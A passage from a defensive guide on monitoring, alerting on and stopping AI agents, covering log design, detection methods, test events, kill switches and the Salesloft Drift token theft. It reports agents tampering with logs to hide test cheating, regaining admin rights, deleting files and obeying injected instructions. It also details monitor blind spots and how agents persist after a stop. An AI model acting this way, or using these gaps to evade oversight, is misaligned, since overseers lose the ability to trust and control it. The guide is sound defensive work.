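| Tool call and arguments | Send mail, with the recipient, subject and full text | What exactly did it try to do? |
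| Identity and permissions | The agent's own account, with a mail token limited to known suppliers | What else could it have done at that moment? |
| Approval | Allowed under rule 12 of the policy of 3 March, no person asked | Who or what let it through? |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message | Did it happen? |

Goli wants the record to include the permissions in force when the agent acted, because they may differ from those it had at launch. The software that applied the rule, not the model, should fill in the approval field. It also helps to record whether the content was saved to the agent's memory, where it could influence a task a month later.

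The scaffolding should log each request before the action runs, so that the record survives if the agent wipes the server, and add the result afterwards. It should log refused requests in the same way as allowed ones. Some model suppliers also provide the model's written reasoning, which can help an analyst understand an odd step, but the tool call is better evidence of what the agent did.

### Joining agent records to other logs

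The agent's record covers only what passes through the scaffolding. If a coding agent runs a script that opens a hundred connections, the record shows only the one command. Other logs can show what the command led to.

| Log | What it adds | Mismatch to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Destinations and amounts of data | Traffic from the agent's server that matches no tool call |
| Identity | When and where someone or something used a token | The agent's token in use while it has no task |
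| Cloud | New, changed and deleted servers, storage and accounts | A new account that no recorded step requested |
| Mail or ledger | What the service really did | Forty messages sent, but only three in the agent's record |

Engineers can join these logs by having the scaffolding attach the task number to every request. Some services can't store the number, so the analyst has to match their entries by account and time, which works only if each agent has its own account and the clocks agree. If the mail server's clock is off by 90 seconds and the agent takes a step every two seconds, the analyst could match a message to a step up to 45 steps away from the one that sent it.

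NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restricting agents to an approved list of network destinations where possible, and sending any traffic they need through a monitored gateway. The SOC can then monitor all its agents' traffic in one place. According to Goli, the data transfers that gave the agents away in AISI's July tests went through Tor, a network that can hide where traffic comes from. An invoice agent has no reason to use Tor, so an analyst could act on a Tor alert before reading anything else.

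### Storage, privacy and keeping logs out of reach

Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a day. At 10 kilobytes per action, the records come to 10 gigabytes a day, or about 3.7 terabytes a year. The scaffolding sends the model all the accumulated text at every call, and if engineers log that text every time, at perhaps 200 kilobytes per call, they will store 73 terabytes a year, most of it repetition. With a searchable log system that charges £2 per gigabyte, the daily bill would rise from £20 to £400.

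Engineers can avoid most of the repetition by storing each document once and referring to it by a fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. They should keep full copies of web pages, since the owners may change them. Moving records to cheaper, slower storage after a month or so also cuts costs. Goli adds that an agent summarising public documents doesn't need the same records as one that can move money or change production systems.

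Full records create a privacy problem because the log becomes a second copy of everything the agent has read, including bank details and personal letters. Software should remove passwords and access tokens before it writes an entry. It can replace account numbers with codes, always using the same code for the same number. An analyst can then see that a supplier's bank account changed between two invoices without seeing either number. The team can keep message contents in a separate store and require analysts to give a reason, which the system records, each time they open it.

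The log also shows how the clerks work. If managers use it to rate the clerks, they may move their questions to a private chatbot that the SOC can't monitor, so the organisation should tell staff what it records and use the log only for security. The log also needs a deletion date. European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, and the EU AI Act will require logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

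Agents must not be able to change their own logs. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs while hiding how they had cheated on their tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The scaffolding should immediately send each record to a separate system, using an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them. Neither the agent nor the engineers who run it should hold a token for that system.

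Each entry can also include the fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters or removes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the team should save the latest fingerprint somewhere else every hour. The owner should decide what each agent does when the log is unavailable. An agent that can send payments should stop until it can write to the log again, while one that only searches documents could store its entries locally for an hour.

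### Signals that deserve an alert

Most signs of trouble have an innocent explanation too, so an alert should prompt the analyst to check for one.

| Signal | Example | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual destination | The invoice agent connects to a file-sharing site | A supplier now keeps its invoices there |
| Repeated denials | Five refused attempts to open payroll in ten minutes | A clerk asked a question that needs payroll data |
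| New token | A coding agent creates an access token | An engineer asked it to set up a service |
| Sudden volume | Forty messages in an hour instead of three | It is the last day of the month |
| Activity without a task | The agent's token is in use at 3 a.m. | Someone scheduled a job and forgot to list it |
| Interference with controls | A maintenance agent tries to delete security logs | They are the largest files on a full disk |
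| New note in memory | The agent saves an instruction just after reading an outside e-mail | The supplier has a new contact person |

Signals are more informative in combination. Suppose one harmless task in 200 involves an unusual destination and one in 200 involves a new token. If the two are unrelated, only one harmless task in 40,000 would involve both. They are often related, though, because setting up a new service usually involves both. A team should count how often pairs of signals occur in its own records before relying on this kind of estimate.

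### Four ways to detect trouble

Fixed rules are the simplest method. A rule might raise an alert when the invoice agent sends more than 20 messages in an hour or tries to open payroll. Rules are fast and inexpensive to run, and an analyst can see immediately why one fired. They miss behavior that nobody thought to write a rule for, as well as harm that stays below the threshold. They also go out of date when the agent's tools change. For example, a rule about e-mail won't catch messages the agent posts to a chat channel after engineers give it a tool for doing so.

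Software can also compare an agent with its own normal behaviour. If the invoice agent usually sends about three messages an hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of ordinary variation) of 1.7, the software might raise an alert above eight, which is about three standard deviations over the average. This can reveal problems that no rule describes, but false alarms increase in proportion to the number of checks. If each measure followed a bell curve, it would exceed a threshold set this way by chance about 0.135 per cent of the time. Checking 20 measures once a day for each of 200 agents would then produce about five false alerts a day, and real activity is usually more erratic than this assumes.

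Such comparisons miss bad behaviour that was there from the start, because the software treats it as normal. They also work poorly for new agents, which have no history, and after a model update, which can change many behaviours at once. They can miss gradual change too. An agent that reads 2 per cent more mail each week will be reading 2.8 times as much after a year, but no single week will look odd if the software keeps updating its baseline. The team can also compare current activity with a fixed baseline from the month in which the owner last approved the agent.

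A decoy credential is a fake password or access token that opens nothing and has no legitimate use. The team leaves it where an agent should have no reason to look, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. *CISA Releases Cyber Decoy Guidance to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Defenses* (Arghire, 2026) describes guidance that presents decoys as a way to detect, observe and block malicious activity. The alert should go off when the credential is used, not when it is read, since an agent that indexes a folder will read every file in it. Decoys give very few false alarms, but they miss any agent that does its damage with the access it already has, such as the coding agent that deleted 48,000 files.

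A second language model can check whether the steps in the agent's record fit the instruction. If a clerk asks about Northgate's invoice and the agent searches the mailbox for "salary", there may be no rule against the search, but the model can flag it as unrelated to the question. This is the only method that takes the agent's task into account. However, it needs a complete record, it can accept a harmful step that has a plausible purpose, and its judgements may vary between readings of the same record. Even at a twentieth of a penny per action, reading a million actions a day costs £500, so some teams will use it only for riskier agents or for tasks that a cheaper method has flagged.

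The three invented incidents used earlier to illustrate severity levels show how the methods overlap.

| Incident | Fixed rules | Comparison with normal | Decoy | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent forwards invoices to a stranger | Alert at the first message, if a rule covers new addresses | Alert within minutes | No alert | Probably an alert, since nobody asked for it |
| Coding agent deletes 3,000 project files | Alert if a rule limits deletions | Alert, perhaps after most files have gone | No alert | Probably an alert, but too late |
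| Maintenance agent tries to delete security logs | Alert at the first attempt | Possibly none, if it tries every night | No alert | Possibly none, since the task was to free up space |

Fixed rules do well here partly because the incidents are already known. They suit actions that should never happen, such as deleting logs, while comparison and a second model are more useful for problems nobody predicted. When a deletion takes seconds, an alert reaches a person too late whichever method detects it, so the rule that detects the deletion also has to block it.

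### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that ten of the million daily actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones will raise nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If reviewing each alert took five minutes, the reviews would take 84 hours a day, full-time work for ten or eleven people.

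A second automated check can reduce the number of alerts left to review. Suppose it examines only the monitor's alerts and passes on 95 per cent of the true ones and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true | Daily review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Monitor and second check | 8.55 | about 20 | 30% | 2.4 hours |

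One or two analysts could handle the remaining alerts, but the organisation would miss slightly more harmful actions. The two checks together catch 85.5 per cent of harmful actions, so on average 1.45 of the ten get past, compared with one for the monitor alone.

If the team measured the 95 and 2 per cent on ordinary actions, the calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. Among harmless actions, the second check must be no more likely to flag those the monitor flagged than any others, and the same must hold among harmful actions. This is often untrue. If the monitor flags a harmless but unusual action, such as a large month-end transfer, the second check may well flag it too, especially if both use the same model or read the same record. If the second check passed 30 per cent of the false alerts instead of 2 per cent, about 300 would remain, and only about 3 per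 cent of the alerts would be true. A team can avoid the assumption by measuring the second check on alerts that the monitor has already raised.

The figure of ten harmful actions a day is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. With one a day, only about 4 per cent of the alerts that pass both checks would be true. At ten a day, raising the monitor's catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent would add about one true alert a day, while halving its false alarm rate would remove 500 false ones and do more to increase the share of alerts that are true.

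Counting individual actions can make monitoring look worse than it is, since one bad task often contains many harmful actions. If a hijacked invoice agent took ten harmful actions in one task and the monitor flagged nine, any one of those alerts would expose the rest. Security teams should therefore group alerts by task, so that an analyst opens one case instead of nine.

A random sample of unflagged actions would almost never include a harmful one that the monitor missed. If one action among nearly a million is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. To measure the catch rate, the team has to create harmful-looking actions and count how many the monitor flags.

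### Testing monitors with planted events

A planted event is a harmless action made to look like a harmful one. A tester might use a copy of the invoice agent, with the same tools and monitoring, to send ten fake invoices to an outside address the company owns, request a payroll file with invented names, or use a decoy token. The tester records the time and task number of each event and later checks which events triggered an alert.

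NIST, NSA and CISA advise testing controls before using them, with both people and AI systems simulating attacks. They advise using AI systems for this only where an action outside the test's limits could not harm critical systems. Tests should continue after launch, particularly after a change to the model, a tool or the log format. An organisation also cannot rely on another's test results. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reports on two simulated attacks by CISA with contrasting outcomes.

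Small tests give only a rough catch rate. If monitors catch 18 of 20 planted events, the measured rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 99 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85 to 94 per cent. Both ranges apply only to the kinds of event the team planted. People tend to plant what they already know how to detect, so someone who didn't write the detection rules should design the events.

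The analysts on duty should not know when a test is running. One senior person should know, so that they can stop a planted event from waking an executive or shutting down a real service. Analysts could start to dismiss real alerts as probable tests, as may have happened at OpenAI in June, so they should treat every alert as real until the senior person confirms that its exact task number is on the list of tests.

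A test should also measure delay, counting from the agent's action rather than from the alert. The times below are for a hypothetical test in which the agent sends four fake invoices a minute.

| Event | Minutes after the first invoice | Invoices sent |
|---|---|---|
| Record reaches the central log | 2 | 8 |
| Rule runs and raises an alert | 10 | 40 |
| Analyst opens the alert | 22 | 88 |
| Analyst decides to pause the agent | 25 | 100 |

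The rule in this example runs every ten minutes. Running it as each record arrives would save eight minutes and 32 invoices. The alert also waited 12 minutes in a queue, and fewer false alerts would shorten that wait. The times in an escalation path start at the alert, so a team could meet all of them without noticing the ten minutes before it. The team should record the slowest result as well as the typical one, and run some tests at night and on weekends.

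### Measuring coverage and noticing silence

A monitor can detect only what reaches it. In October 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could cover only about 75 to 94 per cent of the internal activity of agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If harmful actions were equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of those in the activity it covers would catch about 68 to 85 per cent overall. Harmful actions may well be more common in unmonitored activity, because it often comes from experiments and hurried set-ups.

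To measure coverage, a team needs a count that does not come from the monitor. If the mail server shows 1,000 messages from the invoice agent's account and the monitor has records of 930, coverage is 93 per cent. The team can check the number of model calls against the model supplier's bill in the same way. It should also compare the agents in its inventory with those that have sent records in the past day, because overall coverage of 93 per cent could mean that one important agent sends no records at all.

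A day without alerts may mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor has stopped working. Monitors usually fail because of routine faults, such as an expired token, a full disk or a software update that changed the log format. Engineers can have each log source send a short signal every minute and alert someone if the signal stops for five minutes. This shows only that the source is running. To check that the detection rules still work, the team can plant an event every hour that should always raise an alert, and page the engineer on duty if the alert doesn't appear within five minutes. The page should travel by a separate route so that it still arrives if the alert system is broken.

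A monitor that normally raises 1,000 alerts a day averages about 42 an hour, so an hour with none almost certainly means a fault. Decoys, however, can go months without an alert when everything is fine, so someone has to set one off deliberately every week or so. Each agent's inventory entry should state what happens to the agent when its monitoring fails. For example, the invoice agent could keep searching the ledger but stop sending mail until the monitor works again.

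### The dispute over AI systems as monitors

Frontier companies rely heavily on AI monitors, Johnson reports, citing *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), given at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September. They have a practical reason to do so, because reading a million actions a day at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,300 hours a day, or over 1,000 people working full time. AI monitors have also had successes, including Hugging Face's detection of the July intrusion.

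Johnson interprets the US agencies' October guidance as a caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain models. In the passage Johnson quotes, the agencies make the narrower point that people as well as AI systems should test the controls. The wider caution is still reasonable, because an AI monitor can make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone checks its work. The METR and Redwood reviewers were slow to notice errors by the model that read transcripts for them.

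Some monitors also depend on people being able to read a model's reasoning, which may not remain possible. Liu reports that Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told the same hearing that researchers had already found an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn said that training further models to interpret such reasoning "seems like a very brittle solution". If people cannot read the original reasoning, they have no easy way to check the interpretation. Monitors that examine tool calls and network traffic are less affected, because the gateway logs a transfer to an unknown server whatever the model wrote beforehand.

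Both positions allow AI to do most of the reading. The experts Johnson cites favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI systems. In the million-action example, software would enforce the fixed rules and AI would read the records, while people spent 2.4 hours a day on the alerts that passed both checks. People would need additional time to plant events and to read some complete tasks that no monitor had flagged. A company that used AI for those jobs too would have no independent way to learn that its monitors were wrong.

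## Stopping an agent and containing the damage

Stopping an agent usually takes more than one step, because it depends on a model, the scaffolding and several services that accept its access tokens, and it may have started work elsewhere that continues without it. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, so these controls need to be ready before the first serious alert.

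### Six ways to stop an agent

The methods below run from the narrowest to the widest. The times are rough and assume that someone has already built and tested the switch.

| Method | Time to take effect | What it leaves running | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the task | Seconds, once the current tool call ends | The agent's other tasks, and any script it has already started | One piece of work, left half done |
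| Block one tool | Seconds | The agent, which may find another way to do the same thing | Every task that needs the tool |
| Revoke its tokens | Seconds to an hour or more, depending on the service | The agent, with its local files and any token the team missed | Other software that shares the tokens |
| Cut network access | Seconds for new connections, but open ones may need closing separately | Programs on the agent's own machine | All its outside work, and its logging if that uses the same connection |
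| Stop the host | Seconds to minutes | Copies on other machines, and jobs it set up elsewhere | Everything else on that machine |
| Suspend every agent of that kind | Minutes with a central switch, days without one | Whatever the agents have already sent or set up | Every business process that relies on them |

Pausing a task suits an agent that seems stuck or confused, because the team can read the work so far and then let the agent resume. Pausing works only if the scaffolding still responds to commands. Blocking a tool lets the agent keep working, but if the SOC blocks the invoice agent's mail tool, the agent may try to reach the supplier through a chat channel. Blocking every tool that can send anything outside the organization is safer.

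The services themselves enforce a token revocation, so it works even if the scaffolding has stopped responding or a thief is using the token from another computer. How quickly it takes effect depends on how each service checks tokens. Some services check the token with its issuer on every call and reject a revoked one immediately. Others check only the signature and expiry time inside the token, so they accept it until it expires, and the team has to block the agent at the service or at the network gateway instead. Many agents also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. If the team doesn't revoke it too, the agent can replace a revoked access token within seconds.

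Disabling an agent's account may not stop the agent. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide for organisations facing automated attacks, warns that blocking new sign-ins may not end a session that is already open. It suggests testing this by opening a session with a practice account, disabling the account and checking that the session ends without disrupting other users.

If the model runs on a supplier's servers, cutting the agent's network access also cuts it off from the model, so it can't choose another step. However, a script the agent started earlier can still delete local files. The gateway should keep the route to the log store open so that the team can still monitor the agent while intervening.

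Stopping the host also ends local scripts, but many organisations run software that automatically restarts failed programs, so responders have to turn that software off first. A shutdown also erases the machine's working memory, so they should save evidence beforehand if stopping the harm can wait.

Suspending every agent of one kind makes sense when the fault lies in something they share, such as a model version or a poisoned store of notes. This is slow without a complete list of them. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July, and on 29 July it was still finding a version of the research model to shut down.

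These methods work best together. If an invoice agent is leaking documents, the analyst can pause the task, which takes effect immediately, and then revoke the agent's mail token in case the pause fails.

### What can continue after the stop

A main agent may have handed work to sub-agents that hold their own tokens. If it started three and each of those started three more, pausing the main agent leaves 12 others running. The scaffolding should record which agent started which, so that one command can stop them all. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, which makes it harder for a sub-agent to pass its job to an agent outside the group.

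Scheduled jobs can keep running after an agent is stopped. If the agent set up a script to run on a server every night, the server will keep running it with the server's own permissions and without calling a model. Responders need to list every job created or changed since the task began, on every system the agent could reach.

Copied credentials are harder to find. An agent that has read a database password in a configuration file can save it in a note or send it to another agent. That password still works after the team revokes the agent's own tokens. OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights on 19 July with key material left over from an earlier break-in. The team should therefore replace every credential the agent could have read, as well as those it was given.

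Actions may also be waiting in a queue when the SOC stops an agent. Suppose the invoice agent passes 40 messages a minute to a mail server that sends only ten a minute. After 20 minutes the server has sent 200 and holds another 600. If the SOC stops the agent but doesn't clear the queue, the server will spend the next hour sending the rest. The delay can also give responders time to cancel actions, so some organisations may want to hold an agent's outgoing mail for ten minutes. Payments that wait for an evening batch give responders even longer.

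NIST, NSA and CISA advise mapping in advance how an agent could persist, and using single-use infrastructure where possible. Automatically deleting each task's temporary environment when the task ends removes much of what the agent left behind, but not anything it created in outside services.

### How many calls get through

Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls a minute. Monitoring takes five minutes to detect a problem, and a person takes another 15 to decide to stop the agent. The agent makes 800 calls in those 20 minutes. If the responder then disables the account but a 60-minute token still works, the agent can make up to 2,400 more calls.

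| Response | Calls before the stop | Calls after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides, and the stop works at once | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| A person disables the account, but the token still works | 800 | up to 2,400 | up to 3,200 |
| Software pauses the agent at detection | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Software disables the account at detection, but the token still works | 200 | up to 2,400 | up to 2,600 |

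The figure of 2,400 calls applies if the agent received its token just before the stop. If the stop comes at a random point in the token's life, the token has 30 minutes left on average, enough for 1,200 calls.

An automatic response that leaves the token working can let through more than three times as many calls as a slow human decision that stops the agent, so a team with limited time should fix the token problem before it automates anything. Five-minute tokens would reduce the 2,400 calls to 200, but the agent would have to renew its token 288 times a day instead of 24, and it would stop working within minutes if the system that issues tokens failed.

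Once software pauses the agent reliably, the number of calls it makes before stopping depends on how quickly the problem is detected. Detecting it in one minute instead of five would reduce the total from 200 calls to 40. A rate limit also helps, and it works without an alert. An agent restricted to ten calls a minute would make only 200 calls in the 20 minutes before a person stopped it, though it would also do its normal work more slowly.

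The number of calls is a poor measure of harm, since one disastrous deletion counts for less than 800 harmless searches. At 40 calls a minute, an agent would make only six calls in the nine seconds Cursor took to delete a database, so a stop that starts with an alert would come too late.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft of August 2025

Stopping an agent sometimes achieves nothing because someone else is using its access tokens. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and can connect to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025, attackers used Drift's tokens to copy those records. Pausing the agent would not have stopped them, because it took no part in the theft.

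| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform. |
| 8 August to at least 18 August | Attackers used Drift's tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens. |
| 26 August | Google published its findings about the theft. |
| 28 August | Google widened its warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift. |

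The attackers stole tokens for Salesforce, Google Workspace and other applications, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Those that confirmed losses include two security companies, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. The attackers took business contact details and support case information from them, according to RH-ISAC's *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments*.

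One theft reached so many companies because the supplier, Salesloft, held access tokens for all of them. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attacker then used a script to copy records and searched them for passwords and cloud access keys for other systems.

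According to Google's account, reproduced in OffSeq's *OSINT*, the mass revocation covered all active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. The revocation spared hundreds of customers from finding and revoking the tokens themselves, although each had to reconnect Drift afterwards. Revoking the refresh tokens was essential because the attackers could otherwise have used them to get new access tokens.

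But the revocation came 12 days after the theft began and two days after Google's last reported date for it. It prevented further use of the tokens but could not recover the stolen data. Larsen, one of the Google analysts, advised affected organisations to search their Salesforce records for exposed passwords and keys and replace any they found. Reconnecting Drift alone would have left those credentials working.

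According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesloft told customers that it had "proactively revoked connections between Drift and Salesforce" (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*). Customers therefore had little reason to look for stolen passwords until Google's report six days later.

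The first notice also covered only Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported on 28 August that the attackers had also compromised tokens for Drift's e-mail connection. Some tokens for other services may have stayed usable during those eight days. When a supplier reports a problem with one connection, a customer should consider cutting all of that supplier's connections until it knows more. The customer can do this itself if its inventory lists them. Where a service allows it, the customer can also restrict a supplier's token to the supplier's own network addresses, so that a thief can't use a copy from elsewhere.

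### Stopping only the part at fault

Shutting everything down is disruptive, but teams often do it because they cannot tell which part has gone wrong. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) explains this with two criteria, which it combines into four positions. Observability is how far staff can monitor an AI system's internal state, data flows and reasons for its decisions in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour as the situation requires.

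| | The team can control the system | The team cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| The team can see what it is doing | Ideal. The team stops the faulty part and keeps the rest. | Limited control. The team sees the harm but can't intervene effectively. |
| The team cannot see what it is doing | Limited observation. The team can stop the system, but stops too much. | Unmanaged. This is the most dangerous position. |

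An organisation with only an off switch and a basic activity log has a limited view of what its agents do. If its invoice agent writes to a stranger, the team can't tell whether the cause is an incoming e-mail, a saved note or the model, so it has to switch off the whole agent. With a record of what the agent read before each step, the team might trace the message to one incoming e-mail, quarantine it and block the agent's outgoing mail, while clerks keep using the agent to search the ledger.

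The institute gives a hypothetical example of a planning agent that reads outside reports and orders shipments. A hidden instruction in one report makes it order an unauthorised shipment at night. In the bad version, staff notice only after the goods have gone, none of the companies involved can find the cause, and managers return to manual planning. In the good version, software detects the abnormal command, blocks the shipment and lets other work continue. The good version assumes that the software can do the hard part, which is recognising the command as abnormal.

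Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) makes several useful technical suggestions. Engineers can make it possible to disconnect a single outside service or switch to another version of the model. They can give responders a separate control interface that has higher privileges than the agent and keeps working when the agent malfunctions. They can also build fallback modes, such as letting a system answer without its document search while staff repair the documents.

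Partial suspension contains the damage only if the team has suspended the right part. For the invoice agent in the earlier example, a full pause costs £500 and an uncontrolled incident £50,000. If keeping the ledger search running reduces the cost of the pause to £100, the saving is £400. That saving justifies partial suspension only if the chance of having missed the real fault is below 0.8 per cent (£400 divided by £50,000), and few teams could be that sure in the first hour. For the warehouse agent, a full pause costs £20,000. If freezing only new routes costs £4,000, the saving is £16,000, and partial suspension is worthwhile as long as the chance of a mistake is below 32 per cent.

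If shutting down an agent would cause little disruption, the team should usually stop all of it first and restore parts as it learns more. If a full shutdown would be very disruptive, the team may have to start with a partial stop and widen it if the harm continues. Microsoft similarly recommends remediation in stages and expects this to reduce active harm within the first hour.

### Automatic stops and false stops

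In the earlier example, the agent makes 600 of its 800 calls during the 15 minutes a person takes to decide whether to stop it. Software can remove that delay, but it will also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong.

The number of false stops depends on the monitor. In the example of 200 agents taking a million actions a day, the monitor alone raised about 1,000 false alerts a day, and a second check cut that to about 20. Suppose each alert pauses an agent for 15 minutes until an analyst reviews the alert, and an hour without the agent costs £250.

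| Trigger for the automatic pause | False stops a day | Agent hours lost | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | about 1,000 | 250 | £62,500 |
| Monitor and second check | about 20 | 5 | £1,250 |

Pausing on every alert from the monitor would be unreasonable. With the second check, automatic pauses pay for themselves if the time they save prevents one £50,000 loss every 40 days. An organisation with fewer real incidents could pause automatically only on the most reliable signals, such as the use of a decoy credential.

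An outsider can also cause false stops deliberately. If they learn that a certain phrase in an e-mail makes the software pause the invoice agent, they can send it every morning and keep the agent out of use. To limit this, the security team can cap automatic stops, so that once the software has paused, say, five agents in an hour, a person decides whether to pause any more. In a real attack on many agents, however, the sixth would keep running until that person acted.

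The FBI recommends starting with narrow, reversible automatic protections on systems where staff have tested them. Each should have a review time, and the team should decide which may lapse and which stay until someone confirms that the danger has passed. A temporary speed limit could safely lapse after an hour, but a paused agent should stay paused because the fault may still be there when the timer ends.

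Fixed rules are a better basis for automatic stops than another agent that chooses its own response. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who has written about this problem in systems that use language models to respond to incidents, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. A rule that pauses one agent and then calls a person can't compound its own mistake this way.

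Agents that run essential services need different treatment because stopping one can itself be dangerous. An agent might adjust the pumps at a waterworks, for example. If software shuts it down while a tank is filling, the pumps may stay at their last setting and the tank may overflow. A safe stop would return the pumps to an ordinary controller with fixed limits, and engineers have to build and test that handover before they give the agent control of the pumps.

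According to the FBI, limiting what an industrial or safety system can do is sometimes less risky than shutting it down completely. A restricted system might accept only known users and approved networks and run without non-essential functions. The FBI says the person with authority over an essential service should decide on any action that could interrupt it. That person should write down in advance when they would take the service offline, for example if data theft is in progress or people are at risk, and name someone to decide if they can't be reached. The FBI also recommends a simple map of the systems, suppliers and business functions that a shutdown would affect.

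For most office agents, it is better to have software pause the agent automatically while the number of calls is still small, then have a person decide whether to widen the stop or investigate a false alarm. For an essential service, software should be allowed only to move the agent into a restricted mode that the operators have tested.

### Intrusions by attackers' agents

A security team can't use the switches inside an agent when the agent belongs to an attacker. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026), an alert the US cyber security agency issued on 30 November, covers software packages that use language-model agents to automate stages of an attack. It names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. By November CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators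 of critical infrastructure. It would not say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026).

CISA says the frameworks let attackers work faster, try more routes into each organisation and attack more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. Most of its advice is therefore familiar, such as reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet, patching promptly and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely. It advises monitoring for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools. It also tells organisations to designate people who may carry out containment actions that managers have approved and staff have tested beforehand.

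The FBI launched a 90-day campaign called Countershift on the same day. Its guide describes cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also cites two security firms. One found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move beyond the first system they reached. The other found that in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated that year, data theft began within 72 minutes.

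These numbers are weaker evidence about AI than they appear. Otto (2026) points out in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that the FBI did not say how common the three-hour attacks were. Canadian officials have reported the same timing, but possibly from the same cases. The 29- and 72-minute figures describe intrusions in 2025, whereas the FBI reported that several groups had used ARTEX in attacks since at least August 2026. The 2025 figures suggest that intruders were already fast before ARTEX came into wide use.

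An escalation path that works for an organisation's own agents may be too slow for such an intruder. Suppose the first alert arrives ten minutes after the intruder gets in, and the intruder takes the average 29 minutes to move to another machine. The team then has 19 minutes to isolate the first machine. An analyst who can do so within five minutes has 14 to spare. If the analyst must first wait 15 minutes for an incident commander to answer, only four remain. An executive who joins 30 minutes after the alert is 11 minutes too late. Since 29 minutes is an average, some intruders will move much sooner.

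Approval therefore has to be given before an attack, by authorizing named people to take specific actions. For a website where customers pay their bills, such an approval might look like this.

| Action | Who can take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down repeated requests from one address | Software | A fixed threshold, for up to an hour |
| End an account's sessions and revoke its tokens | Responder on duty | A user reports a login prompt they did not start, or a decoy credential is in use |
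| Isolate one non-essential server | Responder on duty | Signs that an intruder controls it |
| Restrict the site to known users | Responder on duty, who then tells the service owner | Signs of attack on the site itself |
| Take the site offline | Service owner or named deputy | Confirmed data theft, or another condition they wrote down in advance |

Ending one session may not stop software that tries many routes at once. The FBI advises checking where else a stolen account signed in, what it changed, and whether the attacker also has access through service accounts or tokens. An organisation's own agents hold these kinds of credentials, so an intruder who finds an invoice agent's mail token can still use it after the team has locked out every human account. The responder should be able to revoke the tokens of agents on an affected system without asking for approval.

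Granting authority in advance helps only if someone is available to use it. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens says a rural hospital may have a handful of IT staff and no one watching alerts overnight. Both want the government to fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share.

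Until that exists, a small operator has to rely on automatic protections or an outside security provider at night. The FBI suggests asking the provider what it blocks automatically, what it only reports, and what it will not do without the customer's approval. If the provider will not isolate a server without approval, the operator should either grant that approval in the contract or name someone who can give it by phone during the night.

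## Preserving evidence, finding the cause and restarting safely

After stopping an agent, the team has to find out what it did and repair the damage before anyone decides whether to run it again. Some evidence disappears within minutes, and people trying to help often destroy it. For example, an engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent a repeat may overwrite the only copy of the version that failed.

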